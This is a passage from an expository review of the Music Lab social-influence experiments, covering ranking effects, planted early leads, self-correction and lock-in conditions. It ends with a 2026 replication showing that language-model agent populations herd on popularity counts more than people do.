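Listing the songs by downloads changed what people listened to. Salganik and Watts found that in the first experiment a participant had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 7% for a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the chances were almost 50% for the most popular song and 5% for one in the middle. Every influence world in the second experiment was more unequal than the most unequal one in the first.

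The evidence that ranking also made outcomes less predictable is weaker. Salganik and Watts report an increase in *U* of about 50%, somewhat less than the rounded values in the table imply. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

Hashemi and colleagues, who later repeated the design with AI agents, also reanalysed the human data and found further evidence that early choices mattered more with ranking. They tested whether a song's share among the first 30 participants in a world or its intrinsic appeal better predicted its later popularity there. The early share was the better predictor only in the ranked experiment.

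It is harder to say why ranking had these effects. A sorted list shows which songs are popular, but it also puts them at the top of the page, where people might click on them regardless of popularity. Position seems to have mattered, because participants in the second experiment were slightly more likely to listen to the songs at the very bottom of the list than to those just above. Salganik and Watts say this could be a taste for unpopular songs or a side effect of the list format, like the advantage candidates get from some positions on a ballot.

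Later experiments tried to separate the effect of an item's position from that of social influence. Epstein and colleagues report that Hogg and Lerman found position had twice the effect of social influence. Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking contributed more to unpredictability than social influence did. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) concludes that unpredictability depends on how a market uses social influence, and recommends ranking songs by quality instead of popularity.

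However, position cannot explain the divergence in the first Music Lab experiment, because each participant saw the songs in a random order. The download counts alone were enough to make those worlds diverge. The second experiment did not include worlds that sorted songs by downloads but hid the counts, so we cannot tell how much of the extra divergence came from the sorting.

The comparison between the two experiments is also weaker because nobody randomly assigned people to them. The second began when the first ended and recruited from different parts of the same website. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. The change from a grid to a column also reduced inequality in the independent world. Salganik and colleagues do not believe the change in recruitment substantially affected their findings. Even so, comparisons within each experiment are more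 reliable than the comparison between them.

Epstein and colleagues tested the display of votes on a website that showed AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals in 16 parallel worlds. Half of the worlds displayed each picture's votes and enlarged the popular pictures, and half did not. Within each group, some worlds used a ranked list and others a cloud of pictures. Displaying the votes raised unpredictability from about 0.016 to 0.026, and the layout made no clear difference. This supports the idea that social information matters in its own right, but the test was small, with 549 voters across all the worlds. Enlarging the popular pictures also made them more prominent, in addition to showing that they were popular. The worlds without visible votes still had some feedback, because votes helped decide which pictures appeared on the page.

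### Appeal as a limit on luck

Songs with more intrinsic appeal did better on average. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

The most appealing songs had the least predictable shares of downloads. They rarely flopped, but they could be very popular in one world and only moderately popular in another. Songs with little appeal stayed near the bottom more consistently, so Salganik and Watts conclude that failure is easier to predict than success. The songs in the middle varied most in rank, because many had similar shares and a few extra downloads could move a song several places.

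Even this limited protection is less certain than it sounds, because each song had only 16 chances to do unusually well or badly, eight in each experiment. An upset that happens in one world out of 20 would be absent from all 16 about 44% of the time.

Salganik and Watts also calculated how much intrinsic appeal helps to predict each song's share of downloads in a single influence world of the second experiment. Guessing that all 48 songs will do equally well assigns 38.5% of downloads to the wrong songs. Knowing every song's intrinsic appeal reduces this only to 32.5%. Using the shares from another completed influence world would work about as well, since the table shows that two such worlds typically differ by 31%.

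Averages over several worlds were much more stable. Across the 48 songs, average rank in the eight influence worlds of the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with average rank in those of the second. Someone who saw only these averages would think the market was highly predictable.

### Other people and shorter lists

Most participants in both experiments were American teenagers and young adults, and some research suggests that younger people conform more. The team therefore ran a third experiment with 2,930 people, a more international group who were mostly 25 or older. It used the ranked list and had one independent world, but only two influence worlds.

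Inequality in the third experiment was about the same as in the second, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", by the singer Dante, was in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight influence worlds. In the third experiment, it finished sixth in one world and fifth in the other. Using an influence world from the third experiment to predict one from the second would have reduced the error by only 2% compared with guessing equal shares.

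Unpredictability appeared to be lower with the older participants, though two worlds provide only one pair to compare. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because people in these influence worlds listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. People who try more songs are less likely to overlook a good one that had a slow start.

Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Antenore and colleagues that fits this explanation. It used only 10 songs in a supervised laboratory and found no evidence of social influence. Epstein and colleagues argue that participants could listen to every song, so they did not need popularity as a shortcut. Salganik and colleagues had similarly predicted that using more than 48 songs would increase both inequality and unpredictability. None of these comparisons isolated the number of songs people tried, but together they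 suggest that popularity counts matter most when there are too many options to examine.

### How firm the estimates are

Eight worlds give only a rough estimate of how widely a song's share can vary. The 28 pairs of worlds make the sample look larger than it is, because each world appears in seven of them. For one song, a standard deviation estimated from eight worlds is typically off by about a quarter. *U* is steadier because it averages over 48 songs, but it can still miss an infrequent outcome.

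We also don't know whether the worlds would have remained different with more participants. Salganik and colleagues found that *U* was fairly stable by the end of each experiment and thought a longer one would probably have given similar results. But in the urn models, shares can look settled while they are still drifting slowly, so a stable *U* over several hundred participants does not rule out later convergence.

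Borghesi and Bouchaud studied this question with a mathematical model in which a person picks a song if its general attraction, the person's own taste and the pull of its popularity add up to more than a threshold. A parameter *J* sets the strength of popularity's pull. If *J* is below a critical value of about 0.29, *U* falls to zero as the population grows, and any differences between worlds are temporary. If *J* is above that value, the differences remain however many people take part.

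They found that *J* = 0.17 reproduced the results of the first experiment and *J* = 0.30 those of the second. In this model, the worlds with randomly ordered songs would eventually have agreed, but the second estimate is too close to the critical value to tell whether the worlds with ranked songs would have too. The model also simplifies the experiments by treating listening and downloading as a single decision.

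Salganik and Watts took a more direct approach in a fourth experiment. They inverted the popularity counts, giving unpopular songs a false lead, to see whether the lead would fade. Van de Rijt later looked for signs of self-correction in the original Music Lab data.

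## Human experiments on whether an early lead lasts

An option that leads early and wins later may have won because it was better. To isolate the effect of the lead itself, several researchers gave options artificial early leads and observed what later participants chose.

### Planted leads

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes the fourth Music Lab experiment, which had 12,207 participants. The researchers let true download counts build up, then inverted them in two worlds. The most and least popular songs swapped download counts and places in the list, as did the second and 47th most popular, and so on through all 24 pairs.

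For most songs, the false popularity led to real downloads. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted order did not last across the whole market. Participants also downloaded fewer songs in total, presumably because the list steered them toward songs they liked less.

The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested the effect of a single early vote on a discussion site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each of more than 100,000 new comments one positive vote, one negative vote or no vote. Comments given a positive vote were more likely to receive further positive votes than comments given no vote. Comments given a negative vote attracted more negative votes but also more positive ones, and the net effect was close to zero.

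Arnout van de Rijt and three other sociologists planted early successes on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org (Healy 2014, *success breeds success up to a point*). On Kickstarter, they picked projects that had no donations yet and randomly gave each one zero, one or four donations. Projects with four planted donations later received 8.16 times as many donations from other people as projects with none. But they received only 1.91 times as many as projects with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The planted donations made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal.

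Effects on Epinions were smaller. Reviews that started with four positive ratings went on to collect 1.19 times as many as reviews that started with none, but slightly fewer than reviews that started with one. The first positive rating therefore seems to matter far more than the next three. Stony Brook University's *study shows success breeds success* likewise notes that greater initial success did not produce greater later success.

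The original petition experiment found that planted signatures had no significant effect on how many people signed, but it used only 200 petitions, which varied a lot. In *success breeds success in collective political behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) repeated it with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of planted signatures. More planted signatures led to more real ones, though the effect was small.

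### Whether a lead reproduces itself

An early lead can make people more likely to choose an option and still fade. It lasts only if the people who see it choose the option at least as often as the people before them did.

*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalyzes earlier experiments to examine whether early leads could have sustained themselves. In a hypothetical example from the paper, 15% of people would choose option A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group choose it. A second group of the same size sees this result and 55% of them choose A, so the overall share falls to 75%. A third group sees this smaller lead and fewer than half choose A, so the lead shrinks again.

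In a classic social psychology experiment from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after they had heard several actors give the same wrong answer. Goeree and colleagues (2007) had people guess which of two urns a coloured ball came from. Participants could see everyone's earlier guesses and were paid for being right. Willer and colleagues (2009) had people rate two glasses of the same wine after seeing four fake ratings that all put the same glass ahead.

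| What people saw | Earlier share for the favoured option | Share among the next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Asch: everyone gives the wrong line | 100% | 37% |
| Asch: one person gives the right line | 87.5% | 9% |
| Urns: large majority for the wrong urn | 90% | 77% |
| Urns: smaller majority for the wrong urn | 64% | 57% |
| Identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Kickstarter: four donations against one | 80% | 66% |
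| Epinions: four ratings against one | 80% | 48% |

In every row, the leading option's share of the next choices is smaller than its earlier share, so its lead would shrink. The urn result is especially surprising because standard economic theory predicts lock-in there. After several people have guessed the same urn, it is rational for the next person to ignore their own ball and copy the others, and the same is true for everyone afterwards. Real participants gave too much weight to their own ball for this to happen.

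Some rows are weaker evidence than others. In the rows that start at 100%, the leading option's share could hardly have done anything but fall, since a single dissenter lowers it. The Kickstarter and Epinions rows compare totals for separate projects and reviews as if they were competing options, but no donor or reader saw that comparison.

The rows also provide little evidence about narrow leads, because only one starts below 80%. An influence curve could lie below the diagonal at 80% or 90% and still be above it at 52%. A large lead would then shrink to a small one and stop there.

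### Music Lab in two halves

Van de Rijt also looked for self-correction in the original Music Lab worlds, where all the counts were true. He split each world's downloads chronologically into two equal halves and counted each song's downloads separately in each half, so a song could not keep its place in the second half on old downloads alone.

Each half is then compared with the independent world by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the songs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If the correlation is higher in the second half, later participants' choices matched the songs' intrinsic appeal more closely than earlier participants' choices did.

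The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. The exception was a world that ranked the songs by downloads, where a song that did only moderately well elsewhere beat the favourite of every other world in both halves. Hashemi and colleagues recalculated the averages by the same method. The mean rose from 0.633 to 0.773 in the worlds that showed counts but listed the songs in random order, and from 0.575 to 0.660 in the worlds that ranked them by downloads.

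A few hundred downloads give only a rough ranking of 48 songs, so a correlation of 1 was never possible. To set a benchmark, Van de Rijt drew samples of the same size from the independent world and found correlations of 0.83 in the first half of both experiments, and 0.79 and 0.75 in the second half. By the end, correlations in the randomly ordered worlds had almost reached this benchmark. In the ranked worlds, about a third of the initial shortfall remained. This fits the model of Borghesi and Bouchaud, in which the randomly ordered worlds would eventually have agreed and the ranked worlds were a borderline case.

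The false leads created by inverting the counts faded too. In 20 of the 24 pairs, the swap had favoured the song with less intrinsic appeal, and that song's advantage had shrunk by the end of the experiment in all 20 pairs in both worlds. Among the later participants, the original number one, which had started again from the bottom of the list, was already ahead of the original number 48, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. This is consistent with the finding that false popularity partly came true, because the weaker songs got more downloads than they would have with true counts, though not enough to maintain their false lead.

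*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) found that the counts affected only which songs people tried. A false lead could therefore win a song more listeners but could not make them like it, which explains why popularity would move towards intrinsic appeal even if people follow the counts.

Van de Rijt adds that early participants had no useful counts to guide them, so they tried a few of the 48 songs more or less blindly, and many never heard the best ones. Later participants could use the counts to find songs that others had heard and liked. On this account, the counts spread some early mistakes, but their stronger effect was to help people find good songs.

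Worlds that rank the songs in the same order can still differ in each song's share of downloads. "Neon Garden" could rank first in two worlds but get 5% of downloads in one and 15% in the other. Van de Rijt accepts that feedback made the size of each song's success unpredictable, and claims only that the order tends to recover.

### Overturning a 93% lead

Van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 online workers because every earlier one had ended before the shares settled. The workers answered seven questions with two options each, such as which of two wallpapers they preferred or which of two film stars should be president. When participants answered on their own, between 31% and 41% chose the less popular option.

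The main version of the experiment gave that option a false lead of roughly 110 choices to 10. Participants saw the running totals, which included these false choices. The first 100 participants chose the favoured option about half the time, well above the baseline but far below 93%. The effect weakened as the displayed lead shrank. After about 3,500 participants, the intrinsically more appealing option was ahead on all seven questions. Over the whole experiment, between 34% and 43% of participants chose the less appealing option, hardly more than in the baseline.

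In another version, the software picked two earlier participants at random and showed the new participant only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the software recorded it automatically. Two of the seven questions now locked in on the less appealing option.

The mathematics of this version is simple. If A's current share is *x*, both sampled people chose A with probability *x*², and they chose differently with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). If a person who sees both options picks A with probability *p*, the influence curve is

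*f*(*x*) = *x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*p*,

and subtracting *x* gives *f*(*x*) − *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2*p* − 1). A's share therefore tends to rise whenever *p* is above one half. If the people who see both options split evenly, nothing pushes the shares either way, as in Pólya's urn, so even a slight preference among them is decisive. On the two questions that locked in, these people picked the favoured option 54% and 55% of the time. As its share rose, fewer and fewer people got to see the alternative.

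Van de Rijt concludes that people are usually too independent for popularity information to cause lock-in, and that lasting bad outcomes mostly come from restrictions on what people can see or choose. This conclusion fits these experiments, but lock-in did occur in other experiments where people could see the totals and choose freely.

### A jump at one half

*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a condition on the influence curve.

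Let A be the less appealing of two options and *x* its current share. A can lock in only if the curve has a stable crossing to the right of one half. Because A is less appealing, the curve is at or below the diagonal when the options are tied, so it must rise above the diagonal before it can cross back down at a stable point. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that lock-in is possible if and only if *f*(*x*) > *x* for some *x* above 0.5. They call the part of the graph where this holds the lock-in region.

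Many people may care which option is ahead but not by how much, so they respond the same way whether its share is 51% or 95%. The probability that the next person picks A then jumps as A goes from just behind to just ahead. Such a jump is the easiest way into the region, and its size, *M*, is called the marginal majority effect.

Let *d* be the appeal gap, which is the probability of choosing B minus the probability of choosing A when the two are tied. A then gets (1 − *d*)/2 of the choices at a tie. The jump is centred on this value, so just to the right of one half the curve is at

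(1 − *d* + *M*)/2.

This is above one half exactly when *M* is greater than *d*. So if the curve never slopes downwards, a jump larger than the appeal gap makes lock-in possible, whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

Suppose that people pick "Broken Clock" 45% of the time when it is level with "Neon Garden", so that *d* = 0.1, and that *M* = 0.2. If the curve is flat on either side of the jump, "Broken Clock" gets 55% of new choices when it is ahead and 35% when it is behind. Both situations sustain themselves, and the end states are 55% and 35%. The method used for the first two-song example gives the probability *P* that "Broken Clock" ends up ahead:

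*P* = 0.45 × (2/11 + 9*P*/11) + 0.55 × (7/13) × *P*,

so *P* is about 24%. If the curve is not flat, the probability may differ, but Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that it is at least

2(*M* − *d*)(1 − *d*) / [(1 − *d*)(1 − *d* + *M*) + 2*M*],

which is 13% here.

If the two numbers are reversed, so that *d* = 0.2 and *M* = 0.1, the same flat shape gives "Broken Clock" 45% of new choices when it is ahead and 35% when it is behind. Since 45% is less than half, any lead it has shrinks, and the only end state is 35%. That is below the 40% it gets at a tie, so the feedback exaggerates the difference in appeal but keeps the order.

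The correction can take a long time. If "Broken Clock" starts with 110 choices to 10, its lead of 100 shrinks by an average of one for every ten new choices, so it takes about 1,000 people to reach a tie. Anyone who stopped after 500 would see the weaker song still ahead by about 50 choices, even though the system cannot lock in.

### Smooth curves need much stronger influence

Without a jump, lock-in requires people to follow the crowd very closely. Gelastopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped model of choice:

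*f*(*x*) = 1 / [1 + ((1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*)) × e^(*b*(1 − 2*x*))].

The parameter *b* sets how strong the influence is. With *d* = 0.2, the curve passes through 0.4 at a tie and enters the lock-in region only if *b* is above about 3. At *b* = 3, a person picks A with probability 3% if nobody else has chosen it and 93% if everyone else has. For comparison, 37% of Asch's participants followed a unanimous group, though the right answer there was obvious.

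The two kinds of curve also lead to different final majorities. At *b* = 4, A has to pass about 60% before its lead can sustain itself, and it then rises to about 96%. A jump can produce a lasting majority of only 55%, which an evaluator would mistake for an unstable one if they assumed that lock-in always produces a large majority.

### The condition in three experiments

Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated the influence curves for 57 two-option questions from three experiments with parallel worlds. One of the experiments, van de Rijt's, had seven questions, each with two worlds. The smaller world had about 530 participants and showed true counts from the start, while the larger one started with the false 93% lead.

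In another experiment, Macy and colleagues (2019) studied how political positions become attached to parties. American participants said whether they were Democrats or Republicans and then whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. There were eight worlds with feedback and two control worlds without it, each with about 230 people. In the feedback worlds, participants saw, in red or blue type, which party's supporters had agreed more with the statement so far, but not by how much.

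On 19 of the 20 statements, the party whose supporters were less likely to agree in the control worlds ended up as the stronger supporter in at least one other world. The same opinion could therefore become a Democratic position in one world and a Republican one in another, depending on who happened to answer early.

A hypothetical example shows how an early lead can last. Suppose that without feedback, 40% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats agree with a statement. Seeing their own party ahead raises people's agreement by 15 percentage points, and seeing the other party ahead lowers it by 15. If a few early answers put the Republicans ahead, 55% of later Republicans agree but only 35% of later Democrats, so the Republicans stay ahead despite the original 10-point gap in the Democrats' favor. If the Democrats get ahead instead, 65% of later Democrats agree and 25% of later Republicans, so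 the Democrats stay ahead.

The message also hid any weakening of the lead, because it stayed the same until a different option moved ahead. When people can see the counts, each person who goes against the majority makes it look a little less convincing to the next person.

The third experiment, by Frey and van de Rijt (2021), used 30 questions with right answers: 10 visual puzzles, 10 questions about art and 10 about geometry. Participants had an incentive to answer correctly and saw how many people had chosen each answer. Each question had 30 to 45 worlds, of which 10 or 15 had 100 participants each and the rest had 15 each. The crowd often settled on the wrong answer on some questions and never did on others.

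Gelastopoulos and colleagues counted a question as locked in if the less appealing option had a majority at the end of at least one world. (For the party statements, the equivalent was a change of sides.)

| | Questions that locked in | Individual worlds that locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Jump larger than the appeal gap | 28 of 29 | 103 of 280 |
| Jump no larger than the appeal gap | 5 of 26 | 8 of 249 |

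Two other questions had too little data to estimate the jump, and neither locked in. The formula for the minimum probability implied at least 32 lock-ins among the 280 worlds, and 103 occurred.

The condition also explains why the three experiments seemed to disagree. In van de Rijt's experiment, the appeal gaps ranged from 0.19 to 0.38 and the largest jump was about 0.17, so none of the seven questions met the condition. The party statements had small gaps and substantial jumps. In the quiz, jumps were largest for geometry and smallest for the visual puzzles, which fits the idea that people follow a majority when they doubt their own judgment.

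### How strong the test is

The 28 out of 29 result looks stronger than it should because one world is enough to count as a lock-in. Even without feedback, an option with 45% intrinsic appeal would win a majority in a world of 100 people about 13% of the time, and it would have a 76% chance of doing so at least once in ten such worlds. Questions with a small appeal gap would therefore often look locked in by chance, and they are also the most likely to meet the condition.

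This makes questions with larger gaps more informative. An option with 40% intrinsic appeal would win less than 2% of the time in a world of 100 people choosing independently. Gelastopoulos and colleagues compared their condition with a simpler rule that uses only the appeal gap. The simpler rule worked for very small and very large gaps. For gaps between 0.2 and 0.35, the difference between the jump and the gap predicted much better which questions locked in, so the jump seems to matter.

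Another limitation is that, in the main analysis, the researchers estimated the jumps from the same choices whose outcomes they then explained. When they split the data between the two steps, the results were largely consistent, but each step had less data, and they describe the support as moderate.

They also tested the more general rule, which depends on whether the estimated curve enters the lock-in region anywhere. It misclassified six of the 57 questions. In one case, the only point inside the region came from four participants. In three others, the curve missed the region by less than 0.02. Some apparent lock-ins may also have been temporary, since a majority after 100 people could have disappeared in a longer run.

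Checking the general rule requires measuring the whole right half of the curve, including shares that a system may rarely reach by itself. The jump condition is much easier to check because it depends only on the behaviour near a tie and the independent baseline. An evaluator could show one group of agents a count of 51 to 49 and another group the reverse, and see how much their choices differ.

That works for two options, but with 48 songs there is no single influence curve, and a song's prospects may jump each time it overtakes a neighbour in a ranked list. Gelastopoulos and colleagues write that no general theory yet covers markets with many options that combine such ranking effects with a gradual response to popularity. For now, the way to find out whether such a market corrects itself is to run it. Hashemi and colleagues ran one with AI agents and found that it corrected itself much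 less reliably than with people.

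## The Music Lab design repeated with AI agents

In October 2026, Hashemi and colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models from five developers. They ran 17 worlds for each model. In one independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts of earlier recommendations. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many times earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in a new random order for every agent. In another eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents also saw these counts, but the songs were listed from most to least recommended. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

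Five of the models (GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) are reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before they answer. The other eight (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-Next 80B and three sizes of Gemma 3) answered directly.

### One agent's turn

Suppose the next agent in a ranked world has the persona of a 17-year-old girl from Canada who likes folk best and also enjoys jazz. The first prompt gives the model this persona and the 48 titles with their current counts, and asks it to choose four songs whose lyrics it will preview. The model picks "Neon Garden", "Broken Clock" and two others. The second prompt contains the lyrics of those four songs, about 150 words each, and repeats their counts. The model answers yes or no for each song, and the next agent sees the updated counts.

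The researchers chose the personas' ages, genders and countries to resemble those of Music Lab's participants. They used newly generated songs because a model might have learned about the original songs and their popularity from its training data.

The counts can influence an agent twice, first when it chooses which lyrics to read and again when it decides what to recommend. In the human experiment, Krumme's group found an effect only on the first decision, which songs to listen to. Hashemi and colleagues write that agents are more likely to read the lyrics of a song with an early advantage, and then also assess it more favourably. Reading the lyrics therefore seems to limit the influence of popularity on agents less than listening did for people.

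DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned song popularity in every log from the worlds with counts. This confirms that the model noticed the counts, but doesn't show how much they changed its choices.

### Divergence from independent judgement

Unpredictability, *U*, measures how much the worlds differ from each other. It cannot show how far they have all moved from what the agents would choose alone. For this, Hashemi and colleagues use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of shares differs from another. If *q*ᵢ is a song's share in the independent world and *p*ᵢ its share in a world with counts, the divergence is

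*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the songs. It is zero if every share is the same in both worlds.

In the two-song example, "Neon Garden" has 60% intrinsic appeal and "Broken Clock" has 40%. If a world ends with 30% for "Neon Garden" and 70% for "Broken Clock", the divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4), or about 0.18. If it ends with 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.09.

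Suppose "Neon Garden" gets 95% in all eight worlds. The divergence is 0.33 in each, but *U* is zero because the worlds agree. If "Neon Garden" instead gets 80% in four worlds and 30% in the other four, the average divergence is 0.14 and *U* is 0.29. The first system is perfectly predictable but further from the agents' independent judgement, because feedback has exaggerated a modest preference in the same way every time. Comparing runs only with each other would not reveal this.

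If all 48 songs had equal intrinsic appeal but a world divided its recommendations evenly among 10 of them, the divergence would be ln(4.8), or about 1.6. In the actual calculation, the researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count, because a song that nobody recommended in the independent world could otherwise make the divergence infinite.

### How far the agents' worlds diverged

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent baselines when agents could see counts, even with the titles in random order. Their worlds also differed from each other more than two groups choosing independently would. Both effects were larger on average when the list was ranked.

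In the ranked worlds, divergence averaged 1.62 for the eight non-reasoning models and about 0.5 for the five reasoning models. In the example with equally appealing songs, a divergence of 1.62 would correspond to narrowing 48 songs to about 10, and a divergence of about 0.5 to narrowing them to about 29.

The next table compares the ranked worlds with worlds that showed no counts. The human values of *U* come from Borghesi and Bouchaud, and the other figures come from Hashemi and colleagues or are calculated from their averages. The last column is again *U* multiplied by 24.

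| Population | Gini, no counts | Gini, ranked | *U*, no counts | *U*, ranked | Choices that would have to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.0045 | 0.013 | 31% |
| Reasoning models | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.0026 | 0.015 | 37% |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.0029 | 0.029 | 70% |

Two ranked worlds of a typical non-reasoning model therefore shared less than a third of their recommendations. Reasoning models had a *U* much closer to that of people. Three of the five had a slightly lower *U* than people, and the other two raised the average.

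Hashemi and colleagues conclude that AI populations were generally far more susceptible to herding than people. The table supports this for non-reasoning models. For reasoning models, however, the difference in *U* is small, and ranking raised their Gini coefficient less than it did for people.

The study also reports relative unpredictability, which is *U* with counts divided by *U* without them. For ranked worlds, this ratio averages 8.6 across the 13 models, compared with about 2.9 for people. But the gap overstates the difference in herding because the denominator includes random noise, which shrinks when participants make more choices. A smaller denominator raises the ratio even if *U* with counts stays the same. People in the first Music Lab experiment downloaded little more than one song each, while an agent could recommend up to four. The ratio is safer for comparing models, since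 every model had the same number of agents and the same task.

### What the first 30 agents predicted

To test for early anchors, the researchers correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents in that world, across all 48 songs and eight worlds. For comparison, they correlated each song's share in the independent world, which measures intrinsic appeal, with its share in the worlds with counts.

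In the table, the first five models are the reasoning models. The capability score is an index of performance on a range of tests.

| Population | Capability score | Intrinsic appeal, counts alone | Intrinsic appeal, ranked | First 30, counts alone | First 30, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.860 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 0.857 |
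| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.533 | 0.389 | 0.844 | 0.963 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0.672 | 0.633 | 0.888 | 0.844 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.812 | 0.674 | 0.870 | 0.872 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.375 | 0.317 | 0.758 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14 | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.765 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.349 | 0.149 | 0.925 | 0.986 |
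| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.341 | 0.177 | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.684 | 0.425 | 0.866 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |
| People | – | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |

With counts alone, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than intrinsic appeal did for every model except GPT-5, and with ranking they did so for all 13 models. In the ranked worlds, the correlation with later popularity was higher for early choices than for intrinsic appeal by an average of 0.19 for reasoning models and 0.60 for the others. Intrinsic appeal still correlated positively with popularity in every model and condition.

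However, a high correlation between early and later shares does not by itself show that early choices influenced later ones. All the agents in a world run on the same model, so the first 30 would tend to like the same songs as the rest even if nobody saw any counts. The Gini coefficients in the independent worlds, where agents chose alone, show that some songs were much more popular than others. By a rough calculation, preferences that uneven would produce an early–late correlation of around 0.8 without any feedback, provided agents recommended most of the songs they read. Many of the correlations in the table are not far above that.

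The correlations with intrinsic appeal are stronger evidence of feedback. Without feedback, each world of 720 agents should have a correlation of about 0.98 with the independent world, by the same calculation. The correlations in the table range from 0.118 to 0.885, so popularity moved away from intrinsic appeal, in directions that differed between worlds. The displayed counts are the obvious cause, because they carried each world's history from one agent to the next, and the independent agents, who saw no counts, varied very little.

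The human correlations are harder to interpret because there were so few downloads. The first 30 people in a world made only about 36 downloads, less than one per song. Chance alone would limit the correlation between their downloads and those of later participants to around 0.3 in the first experiment, close to the 0.316 in the table. It would also keep the correlation with intrinsic appeal well below 1. The difference between people and agents given counts alone is therefore partly due to the smaller human samples.

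These results don't show that the first 30 agents decided the outcome as a group, because the second agent already sees the first agent's recommendations, so the 30 are partly copying each other. In the ranked worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the correlation between early and later shares was 0.998. Thirty agents can make at most 120 recommendations, an average of 2.5 per song. If they had chosen independently, that would be far too few to predict later shares this well. Later agents must have been repeating a pattern that was already firm by the thirtieth turn. The first one or two agents may have set that pattern, or it may have come from a chance run of choices around the tenth turn.

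The correlation also doesn't show what would have happened if one of those agents had recommended a different song. The researchers did not plant false leads, as Salganik and Watts did when they inverted the counts, or restart a world from the same point with one choice changed. Stronger tests of how early choices affect the outcome need an intervention of this kind.

### Little sign of self-correction

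Hashemi and colleagues also applied van de Rijt's two-halves test, which had shown self-correction in 15 of the 16 human worlds. With AI agents, the match with intrinsic appeal improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero. They add that the models less susceptible to herding did not reliably correct themselves either.

Little change is not very worrying for a model such as GPT-5, because its worlds already resembled the independent world fairly closely, so there was less to correct. The result matters more for models such as Qwen3-Next 80B, whose ranked worlds bore little relation to intrinsic appeal and could have moved much closer to it.

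Van de Rijt attributes self-correction among humans to the counts, which help later participants find good songs. This works if people who try a song judge it independently, so that a weak song with a false lead gets many listeners but few downloads. Self-correction may fail with agents if a high count also makes them more likely to recommend a song after reading it, because a weak song can then keep its lead.

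A longer experiment might have shown some correction. Differences between worlds generally levelled off or declined as more agents took part, and a decline could be the start of slow convergence, as in some urn models. Hashemi and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out with 720 agents.

### Lower temperature and more reading

The eight non-reasoning models ran at temperature 1.0 in the main experiment. The researchers repeated the ranked worlds and the independent world for these models at 0.7. Average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75, and so did *U*, from 0.0292 to 0.0306. The order of the models by divergence stayed the same.

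This result suggests that noise in the individual agents is not the main cause of divergence. A lower temperature makes each agent more consistent, but it also makes each agent follow the leading songs more consistently. Enough variation remained for different songs to take an early lead in different worlds. Some of it presumably came from the personas, which the temperature change did not affect. Differences between random halves of the independent worlds hardly changed either, going from 0.00288 to 0.00284. Lowering the temperature may therefore fail to make a multi-agent system more reproducible.

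The ranked worlds diverged less when each agent chose 12 titles to read instead of four. Average divergence across the 13 models fell from 1.19 to 0.75, with a reduction in every model, and *U* fell from 0.0239 to 0.0201. This fits the suggestion from the human experiments that popularity matters less when people examine more of the options. But the drop in *U* was modest, and two models showed no drop at all. Even the most predictable model's ranked worlds differed about two and a half times as much as the halves of the least predictable independent world.

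Relative unpredictability instead rose from 8.6 to 13.0. The longer reading list produced more recommendations, which reduced noise in the independent worlds, so the ratio's denominator fell proportionally more than the herding did. An evaluator who reported only the ratio would conclude that reading more songs had made the problem worse.

### Are more capable models less prone to herding?

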